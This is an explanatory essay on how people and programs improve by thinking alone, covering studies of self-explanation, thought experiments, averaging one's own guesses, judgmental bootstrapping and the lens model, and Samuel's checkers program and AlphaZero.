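An earlier study with 74 students had found no such link. Bichler and colleagues trust the new result more because it comes from more students and more problems, though they say their sample was still too small. Everyone had to explain, so the result isn't evidence that explaining beats not explaining. The researchers also didn't randomly assign anyone to explain well, so good explanations may partly be a sign of students who were learning more anyway.

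Nearly all this research is about learning from something, such as a text. In the experiment on the circulation, 41% of the explanations linked a sentence to an earlier one, and 30% linked it to common sense or background knowledge. The students were deriving consequences they might otherwise have missed, but they had read many of their premises only minutes before.

### Finding a hidden rule

Some experiments come closer to isolating the effect of thinking by giving everyone the same material and changing only what they do with it. In 2010, Joseph Williams and Tania Lombrozo showed people pictures of eight robots belonging to two invented kinds. An obvious rule based on body shape fitted six of the robots, and a less obvious one based on foot shape fitted all eight. People who had to explain why each robot was of its kind found the foot rule more often than people who had to describe the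 robots.

Lombrozo reports that comparison can have a similar effect. In another experiment with pictures of robots, people who listed similarities and differences between two groups of robots were more likely to find a subtle rule that separated them. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the extra discoveries must have come from what people did with them. But an experimenter had put the rule in the pictures, and people who look for a rule that covers every case will do well if there is one.

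Explaining can make learning worse when there is no reliable pattern to find. In 2013, Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder reported two experiments, one about artefacts and one about people, in which the tempting pattern had exceptions. People learned worse when they explained, because explaining encouraged them to look for a broad pattern and they overgeneralised from the one they found instead of learning the individual cases. Karmiloff-Smith's six-year-olds had a similar problem when they kept trying to balance weighted blocks at the middle.

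This makes it hard to give general advice about explaining. Someone trying to learn which of her colleagues drink coffee should probably just memorise it. If she asks herself why each of them does, she may decide that engineers drink coffee and accountants drink tea, and then bring coffee to the one engineer who dislikes it. She could learn his preference by asking him, but she couldn't work it out from what she knows about engineers.

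### Thought experiments in the laboratory

Galileo's thought experiment about two stones exposed a conflict in his readers' beliefs about falling bodies. Igor Bascandziev (2024) tested whether thought experiments can do the same for ordinary people. As Lombrozo describes the study, some of the thought experiments tended to bring out intuitions that agree with Newton's physics. Others tended to bring out the *impetus theory*, the common but mistaken belief that a moving object carries a force that keeps it going until the force runs out. For example, many people think that a ball thrown upwards still has a push from the hand inside it, but once it leaves the hand, only gravity and air resistance act on it.

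Many participants gave answers that contradicted each other. Afterwards they were less likely to make judgements that fit the impetus theory, presumably because they had noticed the contradiction and tried to resolve it. This is some of the best evidence that a thought experiment can correct a belief about the physical world without a new observation.

It also leaves open how people decide which of two conflicting beliefs to give up. Participants might have kept the impetus theory and dropped the intuitions that agreed with Newton. They tended to move in the right direction, which suggests that something favoured the correct intuitions, perhaps long experience of objects that keep moving. But the researcher had chosen the thought experiments knowing which answers were right, much as Socrates knew which line to draw, and someone who invents her own thought experiments doesn't have that help.

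People can also learn from a mental picture by turning it into a rule. Lombrozo gives the example of three interlocking gears in a row. Most people picture the gears moving and see that if the left one turns clockwise, so does the right one. Someone who then pictures four gears, and then five, may notice that the last gear's direction alternates. She can then answer for a row of 99 gears, which is too many to picture, and she can state the rule to somebody else. A set of toy gears would provide an external check.

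### Rejecting one's own arguments

People often fail to notice mistakes in their own reasoning that they would notice in someone else's. In a 2016 study, Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues had people solve reasoning problems and write down their arguments. Later the participants judged arguments that supposedly came from other people, though one was their own.

When participants thought their own arguments were someone else's, they rejected the invalid ones about two thirds of the time and the valid ones less often, according to Lombrozo. The experimenters gave them no new information about the problem, so they had evidently been able to recognise the mistake all along, but had not looked hard enough when they knew the argument was theirs.

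The result covers only people who believed the argument was somebody else's, and some participants saw through the trick. People who reject a bad argument also don't necessarily find a good one, and those who become more critical will reject some good ones too. Still, the result suggests a way for people to improve their reasoning alone, such as putting a draft away until it reads like another person's. Nobody in the experiment did this, so it's a guess that the effect would carry over.

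Some mistakes are easy to catch with a little more thought. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, not the 10 cents that first comes to mind, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Lombrozo cites research showing that people who spend longer on such problems are more likely to get them right, though this may be because careful people both take longer and reason better. Anyone can check the answer by adding the two prices, which makes extra thinking much safer here than on a question about one's colleagues.

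### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works. They use one every day, and they can see the teeth and the slider. But when they try to explain how the slider makes the teeth lock together, many find that they can't.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil gave the name *illusion of explanatory depth* to people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand how things work. They had people rate their understanding of various devices, write out step by step how some of them worked, then rate their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, and the drop was greater for devices than for topics such as film plots. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake what they could work out with the device in front of them for what they already know.

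In 2006, for example, Rebecca Lawson found that many people could not draw a bicycle correctly. Some ran the chain around both wheels, and some joined the wheels with a bar that would have made steering impossible. Polanyi's cyclist could ride without knowing how she kept her balance, which nobody can see, but these people were wrong about parts that are in plain view.

The illusion is a reason to distrust people's confidence in what they know, but trying to explain can help correct it. Rozenblit and Keil's participants discovered that they understood less than they thought by attempting an explanation, much as the slave boy found out that he could not double the square. Trying to explain doesn't supply the missing mechanism, however, and it reveals gaps better than it reveals errors. Someone who can't think what a zip's slider does will notice that he is stuck, but someone who believes it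 contains a small magnet may explain this confidently and still think he understands zips.

### Reflecting after practice

In *Learning by Thinking*, Di Stefano, Gino and colleagues (2014) studied the choice between practising a task more and reflecting on the practice already done. The 2023 version of the paper, which covers ten experiments with 4,340 people, reports that most people preferred to keep practising, but that reflection could help them more, mainly early on, once they had enough experience to reflect on. It also reports that reflection helped with related tasks.

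This would be important evidence about self-reflection if we could rely on it. But in 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of its authors, after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers. She denies the misconduct. That finding doesn't show that anything is wrong with the data in this paper, but it would be unwise to put any weight on these experiments without an independent check of their data or successful replication by other researchers.

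Bisra found only three results, from 241 learners, for prompts that asked people to explain their own planning or performance. The average effect was 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero with so few learners. Prompts to explain the meaning of a concept had an effect of 0.87. On these figures, students gain more by thinking about the subject than about how they are doing, though three results are too few to be sure.

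Bisra also describes an experiment by McEldoon, Durkin and Rittle-Johnson that compared explaining with more practice. Some schoolchildren had to explain as they solved mathematics problems. Others solved additional problems, so that both groups spent about the same time. The groups differed little on a variety of later tests, so explaining was about as good a use of the time as extra practice.

Going over the steps of a task in one's head may not help much either. In *Learning from video tutorials*, some participants typed a list of the main steps they had seen, some listed the steps mentally, some imagined carrying them out, and some had no instructions. All four groups remembered about the same number of steps, though typing the list took much longer. The test measured only memory for the steps, so it doesn't show whether imagining carrying them out would have helped people perform them.

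### Learning without help

In all these experiments, someone chose the material for the learners and usually told them what to do with it. People may not realise how much they rely on such help. Richardson, Sheskin and Keil tested this in *An Illusion of Self-Sufficiency for Learning About Artifacts in Scaffolded Learners* (2021), using a toy that carves letters into crayons. The toy has a *pantograph*, a jointed arm that copies a movement from one place to another, so when a child traces a letter in a stencil, a needle carves the same letter into the crayon.

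To make the toy work, a child has to put a cap on each end of the crayon, fix it in a holder, close the lid, put the stencils in place and turn on the power. If the crayon is in the wrong position or the lid is open, a safety switch keeps the power off, so a child can turn on the right switch and see nothing happen. Trial and error works well when each correct step produces a visible result, but here several things have to be right before anything happens.

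Richardson and colleagues first gave the toy to 43 children, aged five to six or nine to ten. They told the children what it was for and encouraged them to keep trying, but gave no other help. None succeeded. Another 80 children saw the toy set up and then taken apart, and had seven minutes to get it working. When a child got stuck, the experimenter asked a leading question such as "is the power on?" Of these children, 74 succeeded.

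The experimenter then showed the helped children a video of how the session would have started without the help, and asked whether they would have learned to use the toy anyway. Seventy percent said they would. The older children were not reliably better at this than the younger ones.

Simple boasting doesn't explain the answer, because about 85% of the same children correctly said they had learned to use the toy with help. Most also said they had needed help to learn to tie their shoes, and could not have found out the name of the toy's previous user without being told. They remembered the help with the toy but underestimated how much they had needed it. The researchers think this is because the children had worked out part of the task themselves. If a child has tried a button and then a lever, and someone suggests trying both together, she may feel she was about to do that anyway.

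Another 120 children watched a video of a child learning to use the toy with the same kind of help. Only 41% of them said that the child would have managed alone, which is still too optimistic, but much less so. Children were worse at judging how far thinking alone would have led when they had done the thinking themselves than when they had only watched.

However, the unaided children had only one session, and some might have succeeded after a week with the toy. The mistake may also be beneficial. In earlier studies of preschoolers working with a partner, those who more often claimed the partner's contributions as their own did better when they later worked alone. Perhaps they had absorbed the partner's ideas so thoroughly that they no longer thought of them as someone else's.

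Research on *discovery learning*, in which students find out for themselves what a teacher could have told them, suggests that the crayon toy is not a special case. Louis Alfieri and colleagues combined the results of 164 studies in *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?* (2011). On average, students who made discoveries without assistance did 0.38 standard deviations worse than students who received explicit instruction, but students who made discoveries with assistance did 0.30 standard deviations better than students taught in other ways. Useful assistance included feedback, worked examples and requests to explain. Even the unassisted students worked on problems that somebody else had picked and that somebody already knew how to solve.

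## Averaging and modelling one person's judgements

A person can improve on judgements she has already made by averaging them or by fitting a formula to them. Both methods work because judgements contain *noise*, which is error that varies from one judgement to the next. *Bias* is error that stays the same. Bathroom scales are biased if they always read two kilograms too high, and noisy if they show a different weight each time the same person steps on them.

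### The arithmetic of a second guess

Suppose a man guesses the number of sweets in a jar. His guesses are on average 10 too high, which is his bias, b. They also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 10, which is his noise, s. The expected squared error of a single guess is

b² + s² = 100 + 100 = 200

If he guesses twice and takes the average, the bias stays the same, but some of the noise cancels out. How much cancels depends on the correlation, ρ, between the noise in the two guesses. The expected squared error becomes

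b² + s²(1 + ρ)/2

If ρ is 0.6, this is 100 + 80 = 180. His guesses might be correlated because he remembers the first one, or because he thinks of the same comparisons both times. Each further guess helps less. With n guesses, the noise contributes s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρs², so he cannot get the squared error below 160 however often he guesses.

| Correlation between guesses | One guess | Average of two | Average of five | Limit |
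|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 200 | 180 | 168 | 160 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 160 | 136 | 120 |
| 0 | 200 | 150 | 120 | 100 |

He can lower the correlation, perhaps by waiting until he has forgotten his first guess. But even with no correlation he cannot get below 100, because the average of many guesses that tend to be 10 too high will also be 10 too high.

### Asking oneself twice

In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. Psychologists call this the *wisdom of the inner crowd*, by analogy with the benefit of averaging many people's guesses.

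Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with Belgian students, after publicly registering their plan. These are the average squared errors, in squared percentage points:

| Experiment | People | First guess | Second guess | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Original, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
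| Replication, immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The effect is real but small. In the immediate replication, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) fell from about 24 percentage points to about 23. The original experiment suggested that waiting doubles the benefit, but in the replication the average squared error fell from that of the first guess by 48 without a delay and by 50 with one.

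Including the second guesses helped even though they were worse than the first. This is possible because the squared error of an average of two guesses equals the average of their squared errors, minus a quarter of the squared difference between them. Averaging two different guesses therefore always beats picking one of them at random. It beats the first guess only if the second is not too much worse, and in these experiments the second usually wasn't.

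A much larger set of guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain, which in three successive years offered €100,000 for the best estimate of the number of small objects in a giant plastic champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed all 1.2 million entries. About 60,000 people each year guessed more than once, and the average of their first two guesses was more accurate than either. Further guesses brought smaller and smaller gains, as the formula predicts. Even averaging an unlimited number of guesses from one player would have been barely more accurate than averaging one guess each from two players.

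Some of that benefit came from players getting better over the weeks, possibly by talking to one another. When van Dolder and van den Assem shuffled the order of each player's guesses to remove this improvement, averaging unlimited guesses from one player was no longer as accurate as averaging guesses from two people. They calculated that the variance of players' individual biases was about twice the variance of the noise in each player's guesses. Asking oneself again reduces only the noise, while asking a second person also reduces the error from individual bias.

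In the casino data, waiting also seemed to help. Averaging two guesses that a player entered at the same moment reduced the squared error by 16–18%, compared with the typical single guess. For guesses more than five weeks apart, the reduction was about 30%, and the correlation between guesses fell from over 0.8 to about 0.5. But players chose when to return, so those who waited may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

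### Assuming the first guess was wrong

Instead of waiting to forget, a person can try to make her second guess differently. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, proposed *dialectical bootstrapping*, in which she averages her first estimate with one that draws on somewhat different knowledge. They asked people in what year various historical events had happened, then gave some of them these instructions, in outline:

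1. Assume that your first estimate is wrong.
2. Think of a few reasons why. Which of your assumptions could be mistaken?
3. What do these reasons imply? Was the estimate too high or too low?
4. Make a second estimate on this basis.

Averaging helped these people more than it helped those who just guessed again. Herzog and Hertwig say that the benefit goes beyond reducing noise. This is possible because new assumptions can bring a different bias. If the man with the jar of sweets makes a second guess by a method that tends to come out 4 too low, the average of his two guesses will tend to be 3 too high. With the same noise and correlation as before, his expected squared error drops from 200 to 89. But if the new method tends to come out 20 too high, the average will tend to be 15 too high and the expected squared error rises to 305. He can't tell which kind of method he has used without counting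 the sweets.

Later evidence for the method is mixed. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data with other measures of accuracy and reached different conclusions about its benefits, which led to a published dispute. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found a problem with deciding whether the first guess was too high or too low. They begin with an example in which Sally must guess what percentage of people prefer psychology to economics. The right answer is 55%, and her guesses scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her first guess is 62%.

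If she guesses afresh, her second guess will be below 62% about three times in four, and averaging will probably help. But if she first tries to decide whether 62% was too high or too low, she may have no idea, because 62% already seemed the best answer. If she then picks a direction at random, she will move the right way only half the time, and will sometimes move too far, so averaging is slightly more likely to hurt than to help.

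In nine experiments with 8,465 people, Gaertig and Simmons asked some participants to state whether their first guess was too high or too low before guessing again. Stating the direction made people more likely to follow a high guess with a higher one, or a low guess with a lower one. This reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses for most questions, and sometimes eliminated or reversed it. Asking helped when the right answer was extreme, but a person who doesn't know the answer usually can't be sure that it is extreme. Herzog and Hertwig had told people to think about the direction without making them state it, which may be why their participants did better.

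People can also get a different second estimate by imagining someone else's. Fujisaki, Yang and Ueda (2023), in *On an effective and efficient method for exploiting the wisdom*, asked people for their own answer and then for the answer they thought people in general would give. Averaging the two reduced the error for 93 of 150 people in one experiment and 24 of 28 in another. This worked better than asking people to assume their first answer was wrong in the smaller experiment, but the difference was unclear in the larger one.

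Participants in the smaller experiment also chose a final answer. Those who had imagined the public's answer became more accurate, while those who had assumed they were wrong or had just guessed again did not reliably improve. All three groups became more confident, so increased confidence after reconsidering an answer is poor evidence of increased accuracy.

### Breaking a question into parts

The physicist Enrico Fermi was known for estimating unfamiliar quantities by breaking them into parts. To estimate how many cups of tea an office drinks in a year, for example, someone can multiply the number of staff, the cups each drinks per day and the number of working days. If she is typically wrong by a factor of two about each number, and her errors are independent, some will tend to offset others, and her answer will typically be wrong by a factor of about 3.3 (2 to the power √3). But if she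 estimates all three numbers at double their true values, her answer will be eight times the true value. Decomposing the question is therefore worthwhile if a direct guess would typically be wrong by more than a factor of 3.3, and if her errors don't all go the same way.

Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, tested a strategy that they class with Fermi's, though it involves no multiplication. They asked 285 people about animals, such as how long a giant panda lives or how much a red fox's brain weighs. For the second estimate, one group had to estimate the same quantity for two similar animals that they knew well, then use those figures to revise their answer. Another group followed Herzog and Hertwig's steps, and a third had no strategy. The researchers worked out how much averaging the two estimates changed each person's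 typical error:

| Instructions for the second estimate | Error fell | No change | Error rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume the first was wrong | 44% of people | 22% | 34% |
| Estimate two similar animals | 29% | 60% | 11% |
| None | 15% | 81% | 4% |

Thinking of similar animals seems the safer strategy, since it made fewer people's estimates worse, but most people who used it didn't improve. It reduced errors by an average of 2.6% for people who could see their first estimate and 3.9% for people who couldn't. These averages depend heavily on a minority who improved a lot. When Gomilsek and colleagues recalculated them to limit the influence of extreme cases, assuming the first estimate was wrong did better. Neither calculation showed a statistically clear difference between the two strategies.

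Under every set of instructions, averaging with another participant's first estimate was more often the better choice than averaging with one's own second estimate. Participants also gave ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the right answer. Only about a third of the ranges contained it, and no strategy changed this much.

### People who have practised

Averaging one person's estimates helps little when those estimates already vary little. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people between 50 and 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person saw each number ten times in different arrangements. Among 63 people with no practice, averaging each person's own estimates helped. Another 62 people first did 12 practice rounds and were told the right answer after each. Their errors were much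 smaller from the start, and averaging their own estimates gave no detectable benefit. Their estimates had become so consistent that averaging had little noise left to remove, although each person still had some bias. Averaging the estimates of different people continued to help.

An unpractised person's single estimate was typically wrong by about 37%. The fitted curve implies that averaging unlimited estimates from the same person would have reduced this error to about 30%. Twelve rounds of feedback reduced the error of a single estimate to about 16%. Fiechter and Kornell suggest that experts should consult each other rather than themselves. That may be right, but 12 rounds of counting asterisks is very different from a career in medicine, and experts in many fields remain inconsistent.

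### A model of the judge

Many judgements concern cases that a person sees only once, so she has no repeated guesses to average. An admissions tutor, for example, might predict applicants' first-year marks from their exam results, a written statement and an interview. *Judgmental bootstrapping* replaces her with a formula in three steps:

1. She rates a hundred or so applicants in her usual way.
2. A statistician finds the weights for the three pieces of information, or *cues*, that best reproduce her ratings. The formula might give most weight to exams and least to the interview.
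3. The formula rates new applicants.

The statistician can fit the formula to the tutor's judgements without knowing how any of the applicants turned out. Fitting it to past students' results instead, to predict the marks themselves, would produce a model of the students rather than the tutor.

It may seem impossible for an imitation of the tutor to be better than she is. The *lens model*, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how it can be. The name reflects the idea that a judge sees the outcome only through the cues, as if through a lens. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give its central equation:

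rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₛ²)·√(1 − Rₑ²)

All the terms are correlations.

- rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between her judgements and the outcomes.
- Rₑ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcomes.
- Rₛ is how well a weighted sum of the cues reproduces her judgements. It is high if she applies the same weights consistently.
- G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, so it measures how well her weights match the best ones.
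- C is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if she knows something useful that the formula misses.

The accuracy of the formula that imitates the tutor is G·Rₑ. If G = 0.9, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0, the tutor's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.50, and the formula's is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If ratings and marks also follow bell curves, she would put two random applicants in the right order about 67% of the time, and the formula about 72%. The formula is more accurate because it always uses her weights, whereas she sometimes departs from them because she is tired or influenced by the previous applicant.

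If she notices useful things the formula leaves out, such as an applicant's illness during his exams, C is above zero, and the second part of the equation adds 0.43 × C to her accuracy. She becomes more accurate than the formula once C exceeds about 0.29. The formula discards everything in her ratings that a weighted sum of the cues can't reproduce, including her justified exceptions as well as her errors on bad days.

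### How much the model gains

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results for 259 judgement tasks from five decades of research. The average accuracy was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the formulas that imitated them. The formulas' advantage was larger when outcomes were more predictable, and when judges were less consistent or less expert. Karelaia and Hogarth caution that a proper test of such a formula would use new cases, and these figures do not come from such a test.

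In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) looked at 52 tasks that resembled real decisions and in which the judges received no feedback. The average gain in accuracy from using the formulas, G·Rₑ − rₐ, was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. They count 42 of the tasks as successes for the formulas, but the values they list for each task show 35 gains, 6 results of zero and 11 losses.

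The gains varied a lot. When 98 graduate students in psychology predicted other students' grades, the formulas gained 0.17. When 43 bank loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt, the formulas gained 0.03. With four weather forecasters, two of them students, the formulas gained nothing on temperature or rainfall, probably because the forecasters were already very consistent. When ten clinicians estimated people's IQs from the results of an inkblot test, the formulas did worse than the clinicians by 0.14 to 0.17.

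On average, formulas improved on novices' judgements by 0.12 (interval 0.03 to 0.20) but on experts' by only 0.03 (−0.07 to 0.10). This difference is plausible, since experts may be more consistent and know more that the formula misses, but it is uncertain. The intervals overlap, and the order reversed when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a slightly smaller set of studies for measurement error and similar problems, with gains of 0.22 for experts and 0.17 for novices. Only the weather study compared experts and novices on the same tasks. There is therefore fairly good evidence that imitating a judge usually helps a little, but only weak evidence on whether it helps experts.

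Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, ran an experiment designed for situations where nobody has outcomes to learn from. They asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month for one US city, one city elsewhere in the northern hemisphere and one in the southern. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city, without using any of that city's real temperatures, and compared both the curve and the estimates with the weather records.

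The curves were closer to the truth by 0.75°F on average, a small gain given that the estimates were off by about 16°F. The benefit was largest for southern cities, with no clear benefit for American ones. Simply averaging each month's estimate with those for neighbouring months worked about as well. The improvement relied on the researchers' correct assumption that temperatures change smoothly over the year, as well as on the participants' answers.

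Half of the participants could first choose a large American city and see its temperatures. This reduced their average error to 12.7°F, an improvement more than four times as large as the one from curve fitting. Fitting curves to their estimates reduced the error by another 0.63°F. Hardy and colleagues suspected that some people would forget that the seasons are reversed in the southern hemisphere. If someone thinks Sydney is cold in January, a smooth curve through her estimates will still put winter in the wrong half of the year. The participants who knew most about climate did much better, because they could adjust the American temperatures to suit a southern city.

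### What the two methods have in common

Fitting a formula to a person's judgements is a kind of averaging. The tutor may rate one applicant too generously because she is in a good mood, but the formula's weights depend on all hundred ratings, in which the effects of good and bad moods largely cancel out. For the same reason, programs that learn from inconsistent human examples can outperform the people who provided them.

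Neither method removes a consistent bias. If the tutor rates everyone five marks too high, so will the formula, and the lens model won't reveal this, because adding five to every rating leaves the correlations unchanged. The formula also doesn't correct her weights. If she is too impressed by confident interviews, so that G in the earlier example is 0.5 instead of 0.9, her accuracy falls to 0.28 and the formula's to 0.35. The best weights for the same cues would achieve 0.70, but finding them requires an external check against the marks that past students actually got.

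The formula also can't use a cue that nobody gave it. If school attendance predicts university marks but the tutor has never looked at it, no analysis of her ratings will show that it matters. A second guess made from new assumptions is a partial exception to these limits, because it can draw on knowledge that the person had but didn't use the first time. That knowledge may reduce or increase their bias.

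Asking other people removes more error, but only the part that differs between them. In the casino's 2015 competition, the geometric mean of over 400,000 guesses, which limits the effect of huge numbers, was still 86% too high. It had been 19% too low in 2013 and 32% too low in 2014, so players could not have corrected it by assuming crowds always guess too low.

Unlike averaging, modelling produces a list of weights. The tutor may never have been able to say how much interviews influence her, but the formula gives an estimate. This makes some of her tacit knowledge explicit, along with any prejudices. The estimate describes her ratings, not necessarily her thinking. When two cues usually go together, as exam results and well-written statements might, quite different weights can fit her ratings almost equally well. But if the formula gives interviews half the weight, she can at least ask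 whether they deserve it and look up how the students who interviewed well have done.

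## Programs that outperform the people who built them

A formula that imitates an admissions tutor can outperform her, but usually only by a little. Some programs have outperformed the people who wrote them by much more, which many people once thought impossible.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She did not think it could originate anything, and wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If the same is true of all machines, it seems a chess program can play only as well as its programmers could tell it to.

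Alan Turing replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He thought people who found this impossible were assuming that a mind sees every consequence of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Lombrozo's driver, who knew the parking rule but did not apply it, is a counterexample to that assumption. Turing had also written a short program that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to predict from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

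The University of Birmingham's *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* points out that Lovelace was writing about originating things, not about surprising people. The objection is fair, since dice surprise people without originating anything. Turing's other reply was better. He suggested writing a simple program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside it. Lovelace could still say that the machine follows its learning procedure exactly as instructed, but nobody has to know how to write instructions for what it eventually does.

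Turing saw that a teacher who can only reward or punish passes on very little information each time. The result of a chess game, for example, is a win, a draw or a loss, so it carries at most 1.6 bits. The programs described below get around this limit by also learning from their own calculations.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, spent years of his spare time on a program that played checkers, or draughts. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that a computer could learn to play better than the person who wrote its program, after 8 or 10 hours of playing time. The program chose its moves as follows:

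1. It listed its own legal moves, the opponent's possible replies and so on, usually at least three moves ahead and further if a capture was coming.
2. It scored each position it reached by adding up several terms, each with its own weight. One term was the advantage in pieces. Others measured things such as how freely each side could move.
3. It worked backwards from these scores, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and picked the move with the best guaranteed score.

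Samuel did not know what the weights should be, so he had the program adjust them by comparing a position's immediate score with the score it got from looking several moves ahead. With perfect weights, the two would match. Suppose instead that the first is 10 and the second is 14. The position was probably better than it seemed, so the program should give more weight to the terms that counted in the position's favour and less to the others. Both scores come from the same imperfect weights, but the second is usually more reliable because it takes into account what happens over the next few moves.

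The program practiced by playing against itself as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights during the game, while Beta's stayed fixed. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost, it got a black mark. After three black marks, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero, in case small changes had stopped helping.

Samuel noticed that this process could make the two scores agree without teaching the program anything about checkers. If the score counted the squares on the board, for example, looking ahead would never change it. He prevented this by fixing the term for piece advantage himself. If he had given that term the wrong sign, the program would have become better at giving its pieces away, and no amount of practice against itself would have corrected the mistake.

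He also supplied a list of 38 other terms. The program used 16 of them at a time, replacing those that proved least useful. He wanted the program to invent its own terms but found no satisfactory way to do it. The list lacked some concepts that expert players seemed to use, because he could not define them.

In the first series of 28 games, Alpha's play improved from extremely poor to what people described as better than average. Its play was erratic, however, and it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. Because Beta was another version of the same program, games against people and comparisons with moves chosen by checkers masters were better tests of Alpha's skill than its victories over Beta. An average player is not a high standard to beat, but the program played better than Samuel could have told it to.

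### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe AlphaZero, a program that did not use the list of terms. It used one method to learn chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Go had been especially hard for programmers. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody had found rules of thumb that worked for it, so programs had to learn from records of games or by playing against themselves.

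AlphaZero starts with a neural network whose settings are random. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move, p, and a prediction of the result, v, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Training then repeats four steps:

1. *Search.* From the current position, the program tries out many possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of attempts that each move receives gives a new set of probabilities, π.
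2. *Self-play.* It uses π to choose a move for whichever side is to play, then searches again from the new position, and continues until the game ends.
3. *Result.* The rules determine the result, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. *Update.* It adjusts the network's settings, θ, to reduce the quantity

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first part is the squared error in predicting the result. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, this is 0.8², or 0.64. The second part, a sum over all the moves, is smallest when p matches π. If the network gave a move 10% and the search gave it 60%, the update raises the network's figure towards 60%. The last part discourages extreme settings.

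The method works for much the same reason as Samuel's. A search usually finds better moves than the network would choose on its own, so the network learns to imitate the search, and the next search starts from better initial estimates. The network learns from a full set of move probabilities at every position, as well as from the result of the game. All of this is calculated from the rules, which is why Finzi and colleagues used AlphaZero to argue for a new measure of information.

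Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games for AlphaZero and 64 more to train its network. After four hours AlphaZero played chess better than Stockfish, a leading program whose rules for scoring positions people had refined by hand over many years. Once fully trained, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Some critics thought the conditions were unfair to Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match published the following year. It examined about 80,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 70 million, so its advantage must have come from choosing which positions to examine and judging them well.

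AlphaZero also discovered the twelve most common human chess openings on its own. This suggests that these openings are popular because they are strong, and not just because they are in fashion.

The two programs needed different things from their designers:

| | Samuel's program | AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | Supplied | Supplied |
| What counts as success | Supplied | Supplied |
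| Methods of searching and learning | Supplied | Supplied |
| What to look for in a position | Supplied | Learned |
| How much each thing matters | Mostly learned | Learned |
| Which move to play | Computed | Computed |

Lovelace was therefore right about the first three rows. Her remark does not limit how well a machine can play, because people can write a procedure that produces better play than their own.

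AlphaZero is perhaps the clearest case of a system that improves greatly by thinking alone, but it had the unusual advantage of a domain with exact rules. The rules of chess determine which positions can follow a move and who has won, so the program could simulate millions of games and always get the true result. In contrast, a program that practised medicine on imaginary patients would learn only what its programmers had assumed about patients.

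### Predicting the winner

If the people who built AlphaZero could have predicted its every move, they could have played as well as it did. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that the builders of any superhuman chess program have to give up predicting its exact moves, at least without a computer's help. But the stronger they believe the program is, the more confident they can be that it will win.

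Yudkowsky argues in *Belief in Intelligence* that this sort of confidence is a prediction about the outcome, which someone can make without predicting the individual steps. He plays chess too badly to tell the former world champion Garry Kasparov from an ordinary grandmaster, so he would guess the same move for both in any position. But because he believes Kasparov is better, he predicts that Kasparov will win, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong. Likewise, a visitor to a strange city can't predict which way a friend driving them to the airport will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will get there.

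Yudkowsky found this remarkable. One reader replied that the same is true of any thermostat, since people can predict that a room will stay at 20°C without knowing when the heating will come on. The reader seems to be right. To make such a prediction, we need to know what result the system works towards and have reason to think it can achieve that result in the circumstances it will meet.

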